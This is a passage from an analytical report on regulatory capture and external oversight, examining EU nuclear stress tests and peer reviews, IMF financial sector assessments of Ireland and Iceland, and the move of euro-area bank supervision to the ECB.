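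A gap of this kind is a reason to suspect corrosive capture, but it does not prove it. A regulator may have accepted a delay because its reactors have a different design, a plant will soon close, its legal powers are weak, or the operator lobbied against the expense. To tell these reasons apart, a reviewer would need the regulator's files or candid interviews with its staff. The stress-test reviewers were looking for ways to make plants safer, and their specification gave them no reason to ask how regulators had reached their decisions. At most, they could identify decisions for someone else to investigate.

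Comparing countries is also a poor way to find faults that they all share. The written specification partly solved this problem, because reviewers could measure each country against it as well as against its neighbours. This allowed them to report that most countries had fallen short on floods. But regulators wrote the specification themselves, and they would probably have left out any subject they all preferred to avoid.

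The peer reviewers were also reluctant to compare countries openly. ENSREG's main report mostly refers to "some countries" or "a small number of countries", so readers have to go through 17 country reports to find out which ones. The Commission did compare countries' performance, as NS Energy noted, and some regulators were not entirely happy with how it had drawn its conclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*. The Commission does not license reactors, and its officials do not have their own work reviewed the following year by the regulators they compared.

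The Commission also examined independence, in a separate review of the law. It found that the EU's provisions on independent regulators were "minimal". They would not necessarily prevent a country from splitting regulation between several bodies or placing it inside an economics ministry, as Japan had done with NISA. The finding concerned formal independence, and the foreign experts who had just visited 17 countries were not asked to report on how regulators behaved in practice.

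### Objections and the regulators' replies

Greenpeace commissioned *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012). In the summary published by WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, Wenisch and Becker object that the tests had no pass or fail criteria and that the people who carried out and checked them were not impartial. The summary also includes a call for European governments to phase out nuclear power, so these critics had a stake in the result too.

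The regulators explained the lack of pass marks by how they had defined the tests. The exercise went beyond what plants' licences required, so plants had no legal threshold to meet, and only national authorities could order a shutdown. The Commission likewise said that it had no power to judge whether a plant should close. This account of the law is accurate, but it means that the exercise's most reassuring conclusion, that no plant had to close, came from the regulators who had already been supervising those plants.

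ENSREG could defend the reviewers' impartiality by noting that none reviewed their own country and some came from countries without nuclear power. But national regulators nominated most of the reviewers, and each country had to confirm the composition of the team that would visit it. The evidence also began with calculations by the operators, who are primarily responsible for safety under EU law. Regulators replied that they had checked the operators' work independently. ENSREG admitted, however, that the peer review could not verify everything or replace the detailed work of national regulators. The foreign experts mostly read each regulator's summary, so they would have had little chance of noticing if the regulator had accepted a calculation that overstated a plant's safety.

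ENSREG also thought the short schedule might explain why so few countries had looked for cliff edges, and it described the country visits as a "snapshot" that made it hard to judge whether plants complied with the rules. It still considered the differences between national reports acceptable and said they had not affected the outcome. That seems generous, since ENSREG admitted in the same report that inconsistent assessments of flood and earthquake margins made it difficult to draw general conclusions. Günther Oettinger, the EU energy commissioner, responded to the April report by announcing more plant visits and said that "soundness is more important than timing" (World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*).

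Governments assigned terrorism and sabotage to a separate group of security experts, which discussed EU-wide methods and did not examine individual plants. The governments defended this by citing confidentiality and each state's responsibility for its own national security. The safety reviewers indirectly covered some effects of an aircraft crash, because they examined the loss of power and cooling regardless of its cause, but the European Commission conceded that neither group had answered all the relevant questions about aircraft. The mandate also excluded emergency planning outside the plants, although 111 EU reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

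### Topical peer reviews

ENSREG considered the stress tests too demanding to repeat often. In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive and made a smaller version compulsory. According to ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025), Article 8e of the directive requires member states to assess their own installations on one technical topic, invite all the others to review the assessments, follow up the relevant findings and publish reports. The first round had to start in 2017, with another at least every six years.

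Under the directive's preamble, the summary report should not aim to rank the safety of installations. Ranking very different reactors could mislead, but this wording also discourages the open comparison that caused friction in 2012. The review topics are technical, so foreign scrutiny of the regulator itself still depends on the separate reviews held every ten years, such as IRRS missions.

Nineteen countries took part in the first round, on reactor ageing. The European Commission's *First topical peer review on managing the ageing of nuclear installations* (2018) reports no major deficiencies at power plants, but wide differences between national approaches. Research reactors did worse, because countries did not systematically regulate or manage their ageing. The reviewers also set an "expected level of performance" in 19 areas, which is closer to a pass mark than anything in the stress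 tests.

The second round covered fire protection in 22 countries, and 48 experts and rapporteurs examined reports on 122 installations. National regulators chose the installations, and the supervising board could recommend additions but not require them. States thus regained some of the control over selection that the stress-test teams had exercised when they picked a plant to visit. Site visits took place only at some research reactors.

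The reviewers found no critical deficiencies and listed 56 national areas for improvement. Countries had already identified 43 of these in their own reports, and the review identified the other 13. Four of the 13 concerned fires combined with earthquakes, at power plants in Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Romania. At Borssele in the Netherlands, automatic fire suppression was not guaranteed to work after the strongest earthquake the plant is designed to survive. All four countries had been through the stress tests, which focused on earthquakes, more than a decade earlier, so a later review with a different focus still found new areas for improvement.

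The large share of self-reported problems may mean that countries were candid, perhaps because they knew that foreign experts would read their reports and that the answers would be public. It may also mean that reviewers working mainly from documents seldom found problems the host had not disclosed. In this round, an "area for improvement" was defined partly by what other participating countries generally did, so a weakness they all shared would not count against any one country. The reviewers listed such problems, including the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries, separately as European challenges.

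### How far countries acted

After the stress tests, countries drew up national action plans, and regulators arranged to review one another's plans at a workshop in April 2013. The Commission wanted the vast majority of improvements finished by 2015, but member states remained responsible for checking progress. For the ageing review, countries had to publish action plans in September 2019. ENSREG's *TPR I National Action Plans* states that each plan belongs to the member state, not to ENSREG. Some countries have reported on their progress, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation did in *ENSREG Topical Peer Review on Ageing Management* (2021).

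Article 8e gives these reviews a legal force that IRRS recommendations lack, because EU law requires states to follow up on them. The Commission has enforced the law in this field before, when it opened proceedings against twelve member states that were late in adopting the original 2009 directive. But a missed deadline is easier to prove than inadequate follow-up, because the directive requires follow-up to be "appropriate" and a state can argue that it has done enough.

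The UK, which took part in the fire review after leaving the EU, published its action plan in September 2026 under the ONR headline *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review*. The reviewers had listed three areas for improvement in the UK, all of which the UK's own report had already mentioned. An ONR representative said that the absence of new findings "illustrates the effectiveness of the UK regulatory regime", according to *Fire safety at UK nuclear sites praised in European peer review* in the International Fire and Safety Journal. That may be right, but a shallow foreign review would produce the same result as a thorough self-assessment.

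## IMF assessments of financial supervision

IRRS missions and the European nuclear reviews borrow most of their experts from national regulators. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) mainly sends its own economists, who see confidential data on individual banks and may grade the supervisor, including on its independence. The IMF's record before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 is poor, although these advantages should make it better at detecting capture than a visiting team of peers. In 2006 an IMF team praised banking supervision in Ireland. Four years later, after the state had rescued the banks, an official inquiry found that the Irish supervisor had been too deferential to them.

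### How an assessment works

The IMF launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in 1999. In each assessment, a team examines the main risks to a country's financial stability, the quality of its supervision and its readiness for a crisis. The IMF works alone in advanced economies and with the World Bank in developing ones. Any member can ask for an assessment. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, the Fund chooses among requests partly by how important the country is to the global system and how vulnerable it looks. By November 2021, 157 member jurisdictions had completed at least one assessment.

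The host country sets up a secretariat to handle communications with the IMF team and writes a self-assessment for each international standard it will be graded on. The core team has a mission chief and at least four or five other members. One or two assessors usually handle each standard, and some are supervisors from other countries. A mission lasts about two weeks, and a first assessment usually takes two missions. The team meets banks and trade associations as well as officials.

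The team also uses stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would have left after a shock such as a recession or a fall in house prices. The authorities commonly provide each bank's balance sheet and supervisory data for these tests. They sometimes add sample reports from their bank examinations. These reports could be very useful for detecting capture, because an assessor who knows what the examiners found at a bank can ask what the supervisor did about it. The IMF does not share such data outside the team, even with its executive board, and it presents stress test results without naming the banks.

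| Document | Contents | What the host can do to the text | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide-mémoire | Main findings and recommendations | Comment on it | Never |
| Detailed assessment | Compliance with a standard | Comment on it | If the host agrees |
| Technical note | One selected topic | Comment on it | If the host agrees |
| Financial System Stability Assessment | Key findings for the IMF's executive board | Correct factual errors after the board has received it | Voluntary but presumed |

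The host country has less control over the IMF's main report than a country that invites an IRRS mission has over that mission's report, because the authorities cannot negotiate the wording before it goes to the IMF's board. They have more influence over the detailed assessment, which gives the reasons for the grades, because they comment on it and decide whether to publish it. The IMF's recommendations are advisory, but later teams must tell the board whether the country has acted on them.

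### What the principle on independence requires

For banking, assessors use the Basel Core Principles, written by a committee of central banks and supervisors. The 1997 version had 25 principles, and Principle 1 covered independence along with objectives, powers and resources. Since 2012 there have been 29, and independence is the main subject of Principle 2.

Under Principle 2, neither the government nor the industry may interfere in ways that compromise the supervisory agency's operational independence. The head of the agency must have a minimum term, and the government may dismiss them only for reasons specified in law and should make the reasons for a dismissal public. The agency's funding must not undermine its autonomy, and must cover salaries that attract and keep qualified staff. The agency also needs rules on conflicts of interest, and its staff need legal protection against lawsuits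 over actions they took in good faith.

This standard is better for detecting capture than the IAEA's GSR Part 1 because it explicitly mentions industry. GSR Part 1 refers more generally to bodies whose interests could unduly influence the regulator. But most of the standard's other requirements concern formal independence, which an assessor can check by reading the statute, while interference by banks leaves much less written evidence.

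Assessors grade compliance with each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Because a single grade covers the whole principle, a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell whether a supervisor was rated "largely compliant" because its staff lack legal protection, because a minister has a say in its budget, or because banks often get their way.

### Ireland's grades and the Honohan report

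Ireland had its first assessment in 2000. In the IMF's *Reports on Observance of Standards and Codes* (2001), the assessors graded it compliant with every Basel Core Principle. The assessors, who included supervisors from the Bank of Italy and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, relied on the Irish authorities' self-assessment and on discussions with them. They wrote that the central bank, which then supervised the banks, had the necessary independence, staff and money. Under Principle 1, they discussed the finance minister's role in certain decisions and how promptly Ireland adopted EU law, but not the supervisor's relations with the banks. They noted that the central bank could penalise banks, but gave no example of it doing so.

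In 2003 Ireland gave bank supervision to a new Financial Regulator, which was linked to the central bank but had its own board. An IMF team visited Dublin for two weeks in March 2006, late in a long property boom. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) quotes the team's conclusions. The team found "a high degree of observance" of the Basel Core Principles and thought the main challenge was to maintain "existing very high standards". It noticed that banks were borrowing more from other financial institutions, which could cut off their funding at short notice, but was reassured by the variety of foreign lenders. It recommended more expert staff and better stress tests, but said these were mainly enhancements and did not reflect fundamental weaknesses. The IMF's executive board welcomed the assessment, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice*.

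House prices began to fall about a year later. At the end of September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed the liabilities of the domestic banks and later put public money into them. In 2010 the finance minister asked Patrick Honohan, an economist who had become governor of the central bank after the crisis, to find out why supervision had failed. Honohan's team read board papers and internal files and conducted about 120 hours of interviews.

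*The Irish Banking Crisis: Regulatory and Financial Stability Policy 2003–2008* found that Ireland's Financial Regulator had no more than two people supervising each major bank. When those staff made intrusive demands, bankers could complain to senior regulators, who sometimes set the demands aside. The regulator tried to turn some of its general principles into formal rules through a corporate governance code and compulsory compliance statements by bank directors, but dropped both after the industry lobbied against them. It corresponded with one institution for years about serious weaknesses that were never corrected. It imposed no penalty on any bank for breaking prudential rules before 2008.

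Honohan and colleagues thought that this deference and the regulator's efforts to appear "user-friendly" to foreign financial firms "might have partly constituted" regulatory capture. Honohan told an Irish parliamentary committee that the approach had been "excessively deferential and accommodating" (Oireachtas, 2010). The case for capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition is fairly good but incomplete. The regulator abandoned two rules that the industry had deliberately opposed, but the finance department had also raised concerns about one of them. The inquiry also blamed a sincere belief that well-governed banks would remain safe, which the regulator might have held without industry pressure.

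The IMF's favourable assessment may have done harm. Only a few board members at the central bank and the regulator were pressing concerns about the banks, and Honohan and colleagues thought the "relatively glowing" IMF report would have been enough to settle any doubts. As governor, Honohan had some reason to share the blame for the central bank's failure with outsiders, though he had not led it during the boom, one of his co-authors had worked for the IMF, and the inquiry was much harder on the Irish authorities than on the Fund.

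The IMF team had also found stress tests reassuring. In its own 2006 exercise, the Irish central bank asked banks to estimate their losses if house prices fell by 20%, and all of them still expected to make a profit. None had a reliable model for such a forecast. According to an internal report from 2008, one bank employed no economist and had tested scenarios such as the effect of the smoking ban on pubs. Later in 2006, central bank staff showed the banks harsher calculations, which assumed that just over 5% of loans went bad. Four of the twelve banks covered would fall below the minimum capital ratio if they lost half the value of those loans, and nine would if they lost three quarters. The central bank did not publish these results, which came several months after the IMF's visit.

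### Iceland's late warning

The IMF was more cautious about Iceland. Its first assessment, in 2001, had identified risks of financial instability, according to the summary of the IMF's *Iceland* (2003). By the end of 2007 the financial sector's assets exceeded 1,000% of GDP, according to a 2008 IMF *Public Information Notice*. The cost of insuring the three largest banks' debt against default had approached 1,000 basis points, or about 10% of the insured sum each year.

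IMF staff visited Iceland from 23 June to 4 July 2008. In the IMF's *Iceland* (2008), dated 19 August, they wrote that the banks' capital was above the required minimum but "may not provide adequate buffers", and that the banks had come to depend more on loans from central banks. The executive board concluded its discussions on 10 September. In early October the three largest banks failed, and with them nearly nine-tenths of the banking system (Central Bank of Iceland, *Financial Stability*). The IMF published the assessment on 8 December, according to the Central Bank's *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland* (2008).

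The IMF warned the Icelandic authorities about seven weeks before the collapse, but savers in Britain and the Netherlands with money in Icelandic internet accounts could not read the warning until two months after the collapse. A serious argument for such secrecy is that publishing doubts about a bank's capital can start the run that destroys it. This argument does not apply to a finding that a supervisor is too close to the banks, at least when the assessors make it in calm years, such as those Iceland had between 2003 and 2006.

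The warning was also mild given the high price of default insurance, and it was more about the banks' finances than the supervisor's conduct. Iceland's parliament later set up an investigation commission, which found that the banks had lent heavily to people buying the banks' own shares. Capital funded by the banks' own loans could not absorb losses as real capital does, so the reported capital ratios overstated the banks' strength. A foreign team that relies on the supervisor for these ratios will repeat the error unless it asks how the supervisor checked them.

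### The United States before its first assessment

The United States was not assessed under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in the program's first decade, when participation was voluntary. Its first assessment was published in July 2010, after the financial crisis had spread from American mortgages to the rest of the world. That month, Congress passed the law that abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. No IMF team had assessed the agency when it let IndyMac backdate its capital.

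The IMF discussed the American economy with the government every year, as it does with nearly all members. In these discussions it praised the country's light-touch financial regulation and recommended that other advanced economies take a similar approach. A Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) review in 2005 might therefore have been as favourable as Ireland's was in 2006. Assessors would still have had to examine each of several competing American bank regulators against a common standard, and they would easily have found the Office of Thrift Supervision's dependence on fees.

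### Why the assessors missed weak supervision

In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which examines the Fund's work and does not report to its management, published an evaluation of why the IMF had failed to warn clearly of the crisis. The evaluation covered all the Fund's monitoring of its members, including FSAPs.

The evaluators concluded that a shortage of data was not a core reason for the IMF's misjudgements. Staff had ignored or misread much of the information they had, such as figures on credit growth and household debt, and teams working on advanced countries usually received whatever they asked for. In Ireland, the 2006 team saw the banks' growing dependence on borrowed funds but drew the wrong conclusion. Better data on particular banks would have helped there, but the Financial Regulator did not have them either, because it had never examined in detail the security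 behind loans to large property developers.

The evaluators put more weight on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its basic assumptions. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. They were also uncomfortable challenging officials in those countries, who had better access to banking data and employed many excellent economists. The evaluators called this "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". This closely resembles Kwak's account of how status influences the relationship between banks and their regulators.

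Deference to powerful members also played a part. Staff told the evaluators that they could not be too critical of the largest shareholders, and one said "you're owned by these governments". Some large countries openly pressed the Fund to soften its messages, and a staff member described the final meetings in one of them as "negotiation sessions on language". The evaluators found no open pressure from the United States. They thought that self-censorship may have mattered, but that other political constraints were not a major factor.

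A country's power over the Fund helps to explain the praise for American regulation, but not the result in Ireland, which had little such power. According to the evaluators, IMF teams felt freer to criticize smaller advanced economies. Groupthink fits the Irish case better. The Financial Regulator trusted well-governed banks to manage their own risks, and the IMF assessors came from an institution where most people thought the same. An assessor who shares that belief will regard the absence of penalties as a sign that banks are well run.

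The grading method made the mistake easier to make. Honohan and colleagues criticised the Irish regulator for checking whether banks had proper committees and risk models instead of forming its own view of the risks. In 2001, the IMF assessors had judged the supervisor in much the same way, by its laws, manuals and organisation. Neither the regulator nor the assessors spent enough time on individual loans or enforcement cases, where the weakness would have been visible.

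The FSAP's purpose may also have encouraged a friendly tone. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office explained in its 2006 evaluation that, strictly speaking, an FSAP was technical assistance, which fed into the IMF's surveillance of members but was not itself surveillance. A government that volunteers for assistance expects advice, as the IAEA's hosts do.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the crisis

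Defenders of the IMF can reply that almost nobody else saw the crisis coming. Credit rating agencies gave the main Irish banks good ratings in 2006. The OECD thought Irish house prices would most likely have a soft landing, and in 2008 it still considered the banks well capitalised. The Central Bank of Iceland judged the country's banks robust in *Financial Stability* (May 2008). In response to the 2011 evaluation, IMF staff said they had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but had misjudged how much these mattered to the whole system (IMF 2011).

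The reply has some merit, but it overstates how widespread the error was. By 2003 or 2004, most economists who studied Irish house prices thought they had risen too far. Honohan, then outside the central bank, called the growth of credit "a waving red flag" in 2004. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned in August 2005 that financial innovation could make a severe crisis more likely. Investors were clearly worried about Iceland's banks by the summer of 2008.

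A reviewer could have found weak supervision without forecasting a crash. In March 2006 an IMF assessor could have asked how many penalties the Financial Regulator had imposed on banks, what had happened to the proposed rule on directors' statements, and how often senior officials had overruled their staff after a call from a bank. The answers would have been worrying even if house prices had kept rising.

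### Whether good grades predict sound banks

Ireland may have been an unlucky exception, so researchers have looked for a general relationship between compliance grades and the condition of banks. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, used data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's soundness with a Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital-to-assets ratio) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

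The score is roughly how many standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 8% and a standard deviation of 1.5% has a score of 6. If its profits were twice as volatile, the score would be 3.

Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust association between individual banks' Z-scores and a country's compliance with the Basel Core Principles, either overall or by component. They also found no robust association between compliance and a Z-score for the banking system as a whole. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the results cast doubt on the usefulness of the principles for ensuring sound banks.

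Other studies found some benefit from compliance. Richard Podpiera, an IMF economist, examined 65 countries between 1998 and 2002 and found that banks in countries with better compliance had fewer bad loans and lower interest margins, after allowing for economic development and other conditions. *Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) found that Moody's gave banks better financial strength ratings in countries that complied with the principles on providing information. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect on ratings.

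The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Bad loans are scarce during a boom, even though banks may be making the loans that will fail later, and ratings can be too optimistic, as they were in Ireland. The Z-score has a similar weakness, because a risky bank can report steady profits for years. The compliance grades are also imperfect, because they depend on who did the assessment and when. A weak statistical relationship between grades and outcomes could therefore mean that the principles do little good, or that assessors measure compliance badly.

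Either explanation makes the grades less useful for detecting capture. None of these studies directly tests whether the grades can detect it, and an independent supervisor can still make poor decisions. But if assessors could reliably tell strict supervisors from compliant ones, banks should be visibly safer where the grades were good. The positive result for information is interesting because published accounts let investors and journalists monitor banks themselves, whatever the supervisor does.

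### Compulsory assessments since 2010

On 21 September 2010 the IMF's executive board made stability assessments compulsory for members with systemically important financial sectors (IMF 2010). The first list had 25 jurisdictions, each to be assessed every five years, so the United States could no longer go a decade without an assessment. In 2013 the board extended the list to 29 jurisdictions. It included the United States and Ireland but not Iceland, whose banks had been very large relative to its economy but fairly small by global standards.

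After a review in 2021, the list of countries with compulsory assessments grew to 47. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* (2023), 32 of these are assessed every five years and the other 15 every ten. The euro area, where the European Central Bank now supervises the largest banks, is also assessed every five years. That makes about eight compulsory assessments a year. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) puts the recent total at 12 to 14 a year, at about 3% of the Fund's direct spending, which leaves four to six a year for all other countries.

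The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) that the Fund had reduced its coverage of other countries to make room for the compulsory assessments. It considered the assessments of the largest financial centres to be of high quality, but its *2019 IEO Annual Report* warns of "diminishing returns" there. A country that has had three thorough assessments may learn less from a fourth than a smaller country would from its first. But repeated visits are useful for exposing capture, because each team can check how the country responded to the previous team's criticisms.

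The 2021 review also changed how disagreement appears in print. The board welcomed the inclusion of the authorities' views in the main stability report (IMF, 2021). A government that can put its objection next to a criticism has less excuse for asking the team to remove the criticism. There are also signs of stricter grading. Ireland had supposedly complied with all of the Basel Core Principles in 2001, but the IMF's later *Report on Observance of Standards and Codes on Banking Supervision* contains a table of actions recommended to improve the country's compliance.

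A listed country must accept the stability assessment, but formal grading against the Basel Core Principles is still voluntary. A government can therefore have an FSAP every five years, as the rules require, without a new grade for its supervisor's independence.

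## European banking union and supervision above the state

Peer reviews and IMF assessments leave the national supervisor in charge, whatever the reviewers find. In November 2014 the euro-area countries went further and moved the supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank (ECB). They had first tried a form of mutual review, in which national supervisors jointly tested Europe's main banks in 2010 and 2011, but several banks that passed soon needed rescue.

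The case against national supervisors is that they can favour domestic banks even when no bank has captured them. A supervisor that forces a large domestic bank to admit its losses may cause a credit squeeze at home, and the home government may have to pay for a rescue. If the supervisor waits, the losses may grow, but some of them will fall on creditors and governments abroad.

### Spain's savings banks

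Most of Spain's banking losses arose in the cajas, savings banks over which regional politicians had great influence. The Banco de España, the central bank and supervisor, had early evidence that the cajas were hiding bad loans. When it intervened in one of them, CCM, in March 2009, 17.6% of the loans turned out to be bad, more than twice the reported share. Luis Garicano, an economist writing for VoxEU in 2012, argued that the supervisor should then have ordered an audit of the whole sector. That audit came three and a half years later. Meanwhile, an analyst at Credit Suisse had noticed that bad loans rose sharply in the first two months of each quarter and fell in the third month, when banks had to report them. Three cajas eventually had a combined capital deficit of €54 billion, more than 5% of Spain's GDP.

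Garicano saw no sign of bribery. Some of the supervisors who had to uncover the losses had overseen the same cajas during the boom, so they would have been exposing their own mistakes. Until 2012 Spain also lacked a proper legal procedure for handling failing banks, which made it risky to discover many of them at once. But he gave the most weight to political influence. Conservative regional politicians controlled weak cajas in Madrid and Valencia, which merged with each other. The two Galician cajas merged because Galicia supposedly needed its own lender. The state later nationalised both merged banks. According to Garicano, the central bank understood the costs but would not stand up to the politicians.

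This looks more like capture by politicians than by an industry, although the two overlapped in the cajas. Garicano and Vicente Cuñat found that cajas did substantially worse if their chief executives had political connections and lacked banking experience and graduate education. That helps explain the bad loans, but the supervisor's motives for not acting are still inferred.

### The stress tests of 2010 and 2011

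The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought national supervisors together, tested 91 banks in 2010. National supervisors first checked their own banks' calculations, and the committee's secretariat then compared the results across countries. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) calls the cross-checking "a peer review and challenging process". Seven banks fell below the 6% capital threshold, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Analysts had expected about that many failures but a shortfall of up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. By the end of November, AIB and Bank of Ireland, which had both passed, were waiting for a bailout, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

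A new agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test. It used more severe economic scenarios, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) noted. Eight banks fell below a 5% threshold, and the total shortfall was only €2.5 billion.

| Bank | Capital ratio under stress (threshold 5%) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia (Belgium) | 10.4% | In October 2011 three governments agreed to restructure it and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding |
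| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% | Spain nationalised it in May 2012, and it asked for €19 billion |
| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | 7% | The Dutch government nationalised it in early 2013 |
| NLB and NKBM (Slovenia) | No shortfall found | Slovenia put about €2.4 billion into them after a new test in 2013 |

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, later examined how the EBA had done this work. Fifteen people, ten of them on loan from national supervisors, had four months to check the data of 91 banks. They had no direct access to the banks. Nobody assessed the quality of the banks' loans or the collateral behind them, so a bank that had hidden bad loans, whether from its supervisor or with its supervisor's tolerance, could hide them from the test too.

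Bankia is the clearest example. In 2012 it restated its result for the previous year from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. That year the Spanish authorities, under pressure from the rest of Europe, hired the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to test the country's banks again. The firm estimated that they would need close to €60 billion in a severe downturn. The 2011 test had found a shortfall of €2.5 billion for the whole EU. The scenarios differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

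Dexia is weaker evidence of lenient supervision because it ran out of funding, and the test did not examine whether banks could keep borrowing. The European Commission also argued that the government debt market had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). In a reply to the auditors, quoted by FIRSTonline, the EBA blamed the lack of an integrated supervisor and a common financial safety net.

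The EBA could not easily be strict with national supervisors because their heads were the voting members of its board. The law required these members to act only in the EU's interest, but at a meeting the auditors observed in February 2013, most stated their national positions. The board later voted down a finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors of Danske Bank.

### Why governments gave up control

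Governments kept joint review after its first public failure. They responded to the Irish bailout with a harder stress test, and after Dexia's collapse they had the EBA order banks to raise more capital. They agreed to a central supervisor only in June 2012, the month Spain and Cyprus asked for financial assistance.

The euro area's new rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could lend to governments, but Spain wanted it to put money into banks directly. A loan to a government leaves that country's taxpayers liable for its banks' losses, but with direct investment, taxpayers elsewhere would share the loss if a national supervisor had let a bank hide its bad loans. Under the bargain recorded in the 2013 regulation on the new supervisor, reproduced by EU Monitor, the fund could recapitalise banks directly once an effective single supervisor existed.

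The order of events suggests that shared liability mattered more than the discovery of lenient supervision. Governments had known about the leniency in Ireland for a year and a half before they agreed to common supervision. But by 2012 more evidence of leniency had accumulated, and countries in trouble had little bargaining power, so the timing does not clearly show which cause mattered most. Deposit insurance remained national, so each government still had reason to worry about banks on its own territory.

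### How the Single Supervisory Mechanism works

The Single Supervisory Mechanism consists of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries. The ECB directly supervises a bank if its assets exceed €30 billion or, for all but very small banks, a fifth of its home country's GDP. It also directly supervises at least the three most significant banks in each country, banks that have sought money from the euro area's rescue funds, and some banks with large cross-border business. National supervisors supervise the rest under the ECB's general oversight, and the ECB can take over direct supervision of any of these banks.

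Each large bank has a joint supervisory team with members from the ECB, the bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of other euro-area countries where the bank has subsidiaries. An ECB official, normally from a different country than the bank, leads the team. The team assesses the bank's risks, examines its internal models and proposes measures, such as a higher capital requirement.

The proposal then goes to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes a chair, a vice-chair, several ECB representatives and one member from each national supervisor. The board prepares a draft decision and sends it to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body. Under the ECB's "non-objection procedure", the decision stands unless the council objects within a set period. The regulation behind this arrangement is still in force and appears in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision*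 (2026).

National supervisors thus hold most of the seats on the Supervisory Board, as they did at the EBA, and the votes alone would not prevent them from protecting one another's banks. The ECB provides a stronger safeguard because it has its own staff inside the banks and can give the banks binding orders. The board therefore sees evidence unfiltered by the home supervisor, which has only one vote on how to respond.

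### The 2014 assessment

Before the ECB took over as supervisor, it examined the banks it would oversee. According to the ECB's *Assessment of 130 euro area banks in 2014*, the work took 12 months and involved about 6,000 people, including staff from 26 national supervisors. The banks held about 82% of the euro area's bank assets. Unlike the EBA in 2011, the examiners reviewed loans and collateral before running a stress test on the corrected figures.

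The ECB (2014) reported that banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion. Examiners also found another €136 billion of non-performing exposures, mainly loans whose borrowers had fallen well behind or were unlikely to repay in full. Part of the increase came from using one definition in every country. The severe scenario would have used up €263 billion of the banks' capital. Twenty-five banks, nine of them Italian, had capital shortfalls totalling €25 billion, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced*. Twelve had already raised enough money during 2014 to cover their shortfalls, and the others had two weeks to submit a plan (European Sources Online's *EBA publishes 2014 EU-wide stress test results*).

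The €48 billion is a rough measure of what national supervisors had let pass. It was only about 0.2% of the banks' total assets, which may mean that most national supervision was sound by then. Banks had also known for a year that the examiners were coming, and Spain had already cleaned up its cajas, which may be why only one Spanish bank fell short. National supervisors also did much of the checking, so the review was not a fully independent test of their past work.

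### Whether distance makes supervisors stricter

Comparing local and central supervisors directly would be misleading, because they usually oversee different banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) avoids this problem by studying the United States, where federal and state examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither group systematically arrives when a bank is doing badly. The study covers more than 6,600 banks from 1996 to 2010.

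Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On average, federal examiners rated the same bank about 0.1 points worse than state examiners did, which is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of all upgrades. The difference in ratings was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if state examiners had treated them more leniently than federal examiners had.

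According to a press article titled *Sumit Agarwal*, state regulators objected to some of the data and pointed out that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. The complaint is a fair warning about motive, but it does not identify a flaw in the rotation design.

The same economists wrote in an early draft, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), that capture could explain some of the differences in leniency between states. They found no support for this in the later version. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and states that spent less on training were also more lenient. States whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter. But two of the economists' measures, corruption convictions and job moves, are poor indicators of the shared outlook that Kwak describes.

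Haselmann, Singla and Vig studied the European transfer directly. For Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, the key evidence came from German companies that borrowed both from a bank that moved to the ECB and from one that stayed under national supervision. Each bank used its own model to assign the loan a risk weight, which determines how much capital it must hold:

Required capital = loan × risk weight × required capital ratio

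After the ECB took over supervision, risk weights at the banks it supervised rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those at other banks lending to the same company. With a required capital ratio of 10.5%, an increase in the risk weight from 50% to 57% would raise the capital needed for a €100 million loan from €5.25 million to almost €6 million.

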